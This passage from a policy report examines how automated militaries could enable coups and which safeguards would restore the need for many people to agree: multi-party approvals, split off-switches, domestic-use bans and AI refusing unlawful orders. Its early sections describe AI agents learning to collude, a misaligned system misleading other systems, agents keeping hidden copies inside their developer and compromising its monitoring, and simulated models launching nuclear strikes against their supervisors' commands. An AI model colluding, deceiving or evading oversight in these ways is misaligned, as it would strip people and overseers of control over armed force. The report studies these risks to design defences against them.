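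Different models can still learn to collude. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents began colluding because it earned them a reward, and they continued after the reward stopped. When the experimenters replaced one agent while collusion was still rewarded, the remaining agent and its new partner began colluding too, even if the new partner was a different model. Fully wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but a partial wipe often didn't. If military systems behaved the same way, replacing one compromised system might not stop the collusion.

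Developers also train their models in broadly similar ways, which may give the models similar bad habits. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. But models that share a habit of cheating on tests can still have different aims. Two systems might both gain from removing a government, for example, but disagree about which of them should take control afterwards.

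Misaligned AI systems could use an automated force even if some of the systems in it did not share their aim. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for detecting collusion among AI agents, says that persuasion and influence over the communication network can help make a colluding group effective. A misaligned planning system that supplied the others with information could mislead them into helping.

### How plausible is it?

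Most military AI today is too narrow to plan a coup. A model that only steers a drone and recognises vehicles has no concept of a government, but it could still carry out the plan of a more general system that commands it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that defence contractors have formed partnerships with AI companies to build frontier models into military tools. They expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as other AI. They also cite simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, though these simulations were very different from a real command system.

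Having several suppliers also makes a machine coup less likely, much as unrelated software makes a hacker's job harder. Suppose five developers' models each control two of the ten units, and each model has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned and ready to join a seizure. If a seizure needs three of the five models, the chance of getting them is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one model controlled all the units. The chance would be higher than 0.9% if the developers' training methods shared a flaw. Having several suppliers gives no protection if a single model gives orders to all five.

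Such a system would also need to gain a powerful position. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that a long civil war or regional conflict could provide one. A government short of capable staff might let AI take over intelligence, coordination and decisions, and under the pressure of war it might deploy a system it hadn't tested properly. They call this the most speculative of the risks they examine, and it depends on such governments having access to very capable models.

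Misaligned AI systems could also gain control of an automated force by first taking over the company that made them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives her personal view that by early 2027 agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden group of copies running inside their own developer. The group could recruit newer models and compromise the company's monitoring while staff handed over more and more work. By the time it controlled the company, governments and militaries might depend on the company's systems. If the military relied on that company alone, the agents wouldn't have to coordinate with rival developers' models. But they would have to stay hidden for much longer than the agents of July 2026, which made little effort to deceive people and whose activity OpenAI discovered within two weeks.

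## Which safeguards would again require several people to agree?

Nuclear weapons already let a few people use overwhelming force, and governments have spent decades developing methods to prevent their unauthorized use. Torges treats these methods as a model for automated armies.

### Codes, keys and one president

In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with code locks called permissive action links. It did this partly because it kept many weapons in allied countries, where foreign troops or a rebellious officer might have seized one.

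The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In a US missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.

A nuclear force should work whenever its lawful commander orders it to, and at no other time. These aims conflict, because a lock that stops a thief can also stop a loyal crew that has lost contact with the capital. Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Launch Authority* notes that nuclear powers have chosen differently, depending on whether they thought an unauthorised launch or a failure to retaliate would be worse.

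Both devices restrain the people below the president. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) states that US doctrine defines nuclear command as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapon operations. No other official has to agree to a launch. The codes show a missile crew that the order is authentic, and the two officers who turn their keys are agreeing only that it is. The crew could in principle refuse an illegal order, but it has only minutes to decide and knows almost nothing about why the order was given.

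### Why would commanders accept some safeguards and resist others?

Torges sorts the nuclear safeguards into three types. One is integrity of command, which means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptography authenticates the orders, and the systems that carry them are hard to break into. Permissive action links serve this purpose. In the ten-unit army from the earlier examples, good authentication would stop a hacker who forges a general's orders, but it wouldn't stop the general from ordering a coup.

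Containment limits the damage when someone captures part of the command system. It restricts how much of the force any one control node can reach, and avoids flaws that all the units share. If each node reaches only two of an army's ten units, an intruder who captures one node controls a fifth of the army.

Soundness of command is a check on the orders themselves. Either more than one party must agree before the force acts, or the recipient of an order can refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality. This is the type of safeguard that would restrain a lawful commander who attempts a coup.

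Torges argues that commanders have good reasons to want integrity and containment, which protect their control from hackers and misaligned systems. They often resist soundness of command because it constrains them, and it usually can't be introduced without their consent. The nuclear record fits this argument. The US military has locks on its nuclear weapons, but the president can still order their use without anyone else's approval.

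Containment may also lose support when it applies to higher offices. A president would probably like a rule that no general can command more than two units, but might object if the rule also covered the president.

Forethought is more hopeful that leaders will support limits on their own power, because even powerful people don't know who will hold power later and the same limits would bind their rivals. This argument should persuade a president who expects to lose the next election, but not one who plans to stay in office whatever the result.

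### Separate commanders for small groups of machines

Forethought suggests keeping the existing chain of command and putting each lower-ranking officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons. A general could then move a large force only through human subordinates. This would restore the officers' coordination problem almost unchanged.

A drawback of giving each unit's machines their own officer is that the army keeps officers in jobs that software might do faster. The army also needs a rule for whom the machines obey when their officer is killed or cut off by jamming. If control passes to the next officer up, a general could arrest six subordinates and take control of their six units. Control could instead pass to an officer in another brigade, but that officer may know little about the local fighting.

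Torges similarly proposes limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command. Such a limit is hard to define, because a thousand scout drones are much less dangerous than a thousand bombers, and software updates can change what a machine is able to do.

### Several approvals for large orders

Forethought's alternative would let large groups of machines act together only after several people approve the order. Bigger changes to the machines' objectives could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

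This raises the same conflict between "always" and "never" as a nuclear lock. Suppose that moving more than two units requires approval from some of five officials. Each has a 90% chance of approving a lawful order in time, and a 20% chance of approving an illegal one. If they decide independently, these are the chances that an order goes through:

| Approvals required | Lawful order | Illegal order |
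|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Almost 100% | 67% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.03% |

Requiring three of the five officials to approve an order blocks most illegal orders and barely hinders lawful ones. If all five had to approve, a single unreachable official could stop the army from moving, which would be dangerous in a war.

The real figures would be less favourable, because officials who watch one another don't decide independently. If all five approved or refused together, an illegal order would have a 20% chance of approval no matter how many approvals the rule required. But an official who is afraid of picking the losing side can block the order by not answering. In the earlier example, the directors had to cancel a president's key to stop him, so they helped him by doing nothing.

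A plotter could also avoid the rule by giving several small orders. The Modern War Institute warns that "innocuous steps assemble into decisive harm" when autonomous systems act at machine speed. Three orders that each move two units would add up to six, the number a coup needs. The rule therefore has to count all the units moved recently, not just those moved by one order.

Approval can also become a formality. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an operator who must approve a thousand targets in a day isn't deliberating. It contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who rightly doubted a computer's warning of an attack and didn't report it up the chain of command. Petrov had only one alarm to weigh and some time to think. Officials who approve only large troop movements would be closer to Petrov's position.

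The five approvers might still approve an illegal order because they had bad information. If one AI system gives all five a false report that foreign troops are landing, they may agree in good faith to surround the capital. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that reliance on the same models removes the differences in thinking that would help people notice an error. Approvers therefore need separate sources of information as well as separate keys.

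### Several suppliers and an off-switch

Forethought wants militaries to use AI from several projects. It also wants them to buy the autonomous weapons themselves from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could enable a coup by subverting its products.

To use several suppliers, the military would have to pay for several development programmes and make their products work together, and some units would get a worse model than others. If one supplier's systems did much better in combat, commanders would want them everywhere. Even keeping several suppliers wouldn't restrain a president, because honest models from five companies would all carry out the same valid order.

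Another proposal is a human-controlled remote off-switch that works even if the AI model malfunctions or resists. It is particularly useful against misaligned AI because it doesn't depend on the model having learned to obey a shutdown order. But an enemy who gained access to the switch could disarm the country, and jamming could block the signal.

A plotter could also use the off-switch. With three of the ten units, he would normally lose to the other seven, but he would win if he could switch them off. A safer design would give each unit its own switch, held by someone other than its commander. The plotter would then need at least five of the seven holders to switch off their units, leaving two against his three, and the people holding the switches for his own units could turn those off.

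### A ban on using the machines at home

Forethought more tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. The military could use these weapons abroad, but at home only against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. If citizens rebelled, the human army would have to respond without them.

A rule against using automated forces at home, except against invaders, would do a lot to preserve the officers' role in a coup, since a plotter would need human-led units to use force against people there. Torges mentions geofencing, which restricts a machine to certain locations, as one way to enforce such rules. The rule would hardly limit the military of a country that fights mostly abroad. A country defending its own cities would need the exception, and its machines would have to distinguish invaders from citizens.

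A plotter could also exploit the exceptions. He might label the guards at parliament foreign agents, or claim that the government's drones carry a hostile AI and order his own drones to destroy them. He might not need his drones to fire, because people surrounded by armed drones may not want to test whether the ban works.

US law has a comparable exception. It restricts the use of the armed forces for domestic policing, but the Insurrection Act lets the president deploy them under certain conditions, and the president largely decides when those conditions are met.

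### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Forethought recommends training military AI to follow the law and refuse orders to break it. But the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, when a wrong answer would do the most harm. It considers three ways for a model to handle unclear law, each of which could give someone too much power:

- The model could work out what the authors of the rules intended. But the authors might have had intentions that nobody else could see in the text.
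- It could predict how a court or committee would rule. But if every machine deferred to the committee, the committee could stage a coup. People would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed all the powers of government, but machines trained to defer to it might not.
- It could decide for itself what the text reasonably means. But someone might find a loophole that the authors had missed.

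Forethought's firmest advice is to test models on an enormous number of unusual cases, including absurd ones, before deploying them. It also warns that strict rules could make the models much less useful, and so easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. Some steps towards a coup may be legal. Forethought's example is putting a secret loyalty into a model, which might need its own prohibition.

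AI developers' published rules include some of these safeguards. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version published in January 2026 lists a few things Claude should never do, including helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power. Anthropic explains that such seizures have traditionally needed many people to cooperate, and that it wants Claude to refuse as one of those people might, even if Anthropic itself makes the request.

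However, Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledged that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The constitution therefore doesn't show that the special versions the Pentagon has used would refuse to help with a coup. OpenAI made a broader commitment in 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a similar document, not to allow uses of its models that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

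Torges wants models for government use to have at least a minimal rule against helping to overthrow civilian government, but he thinks current methods don't adequately measure whether a model obeys the law or resists manipulation.

A model that refuses to help with a coup gives a veto to whoever trained it, and anyone who can replace the model can remove that veto, so refusal alone doesn't require several people to agree. Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for such help. An alert could reach legislators or judges while there is still time to act, but they would have to decide whether to believe it and what to do.

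### Does dividing the armed forces work?

Counterbalancing means dividing armed forces so that they check one another. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), De Bruin used 16 case studies and data on security forces in many countries to examine why counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed.

The main reason was that counterbalancing gave some soldiers an incentive to resist, not that separate forces found it harder to coordinate. A presidential guard, for example, may expect the army to disband it after a coup. The guard's officers are like the officer in the earlier example who would not join whatever the odds.

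An automated guard has no reasons of its own to resist a coup. It would fight the army's machines only if its commander ordered it to, so the protection would depend on that person. If a bribe or an arrest could stop the commander from giving that order, a separate force of ten thousand drones might be weaker protection than a few hundred guardsmen with their own reasons to resist.

Counterbalancing also has serious side effects. De Bruin found that it was not associated with fewer coup attempts, and that creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. She told Hamilton College that it can provoke attempts by causing resentment in the armed forces. It can also weaken the military and create incentives to repress civilians. Coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, according to the review in The Strategy Bridge, but an armed counterweight makes this more likely.

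De Bruin also compares four countries whose rulers created such forces in the 1960s. Coups removed the rulers of Ghana in 1966 and Mali in 1968, while the rulers of Cuba and Sierra Leone stayed in power. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), who worked on the study by Gassebner and colleagues, remained unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

If a new drone force took money and status from existing units, it could cause the same resentment among their officers, who would still command troops.

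### Would these safeguards lose wars?

The military objection is that approvals take time and divided forces fight badly. The Cipher Brief presents the argument that armies will need autonomous systems to survive and win, because machines can sustain constant pressure that tired human operators can't. Lacey (2026) expects in *Humanity's Last Order* that advanced AI could make war too fast for human thought.

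ARI, a US policy group that wants a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, accepts much of this. It considers jamming the strongest case for autonomy, because a drone that needs permission is useless once it loses contact. But it points out that without contact, nobody can recall an autonomous drone that makes a mistake.

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it wouldn't apply to defences that have to react faster. Five seconds each for a thousand targets spread over a day adds up to about 83 minutes. But if one soldier supervised 200 drones and they all found targets at once, he would need almost 17 minutes to spend five seconds on each target.

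The five-second rule could slow an army in battle but would hardly hinder a coup, because it requires only one person's attention, not the agreement of several people. That person might be the plotter or someone who works for him.

A rule requiring several people to agree could apply only to moving a large force towards the capital, changing who commands it or replacing its software. Most combat decisions would be unaffected, and few of the decisions the rule covers have to be made within seconds. Delay is a more serious concern when an enemy is close to the capital, as Russian troops were to Kyiv in 2022. A wartime exemption would help in such a case, but it would also give a plotter a reason to invent an emergency.

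Some division of command also helps in war. If one system commands an entire army, a foreign enemy who captures that system may not need to defeat the army. The Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University recommends building human influence into every stage of a decision instead of concentrating authority at one point. Speed is also risky for both sides. In an interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre warned of "flash wars" that would escalate as fast as a stock market crash, with no way for people to pause them.

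The trade-off remains despite these replies. Torges concedes that some rules would slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy achieves little if the country then loses to a foreign rival. He therefore prefers safeguards that reduce military capability only slightly. Requiring approval for rare, large orders seems to meet that test better than keeping a human officer in charge of every small group of drones.

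### What does US law require in late 2026?

Torges notes that only a Pentagon directive, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the Pentagon could rescind it at any time. Senior officials review weapons under the directive but don't have to approve each use. According to Torges, no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military, even though such systems might eventually command whole battalions.

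Procurement rules mostly address concerns other than coups. An executive order requires AI systems in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and the Pentagon wants its AI contracts to allow any lawful use. ARI proposes that, before winning a contract, suppliers prove that their systems are robust and support human oversight. It also proposes that they document known failures. The required proof would help against coups only if testers also checked how a system responds to illegal orders.

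The Senate panel's vote last summer for rules on AI and autonomous weapons doesn't bind the Pentagon. Torges thinks the annual defence and intelligence bills offer the best opportunity to pass such rules, because Congress has to pass the bills and can add provisions that might fail on their own. ARI urges Congress to act before the Pentagon buys many more of these systems, because limits are harder to impose once military units depend on them.

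Governments have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to use them. Shanahan points out that the agreement isn't binding, and that the State Department left a similar commitment out of the final version of its declaration on military AI. Even a binding agreement of this kind would require only that a human make the decision, which one president could do alone.
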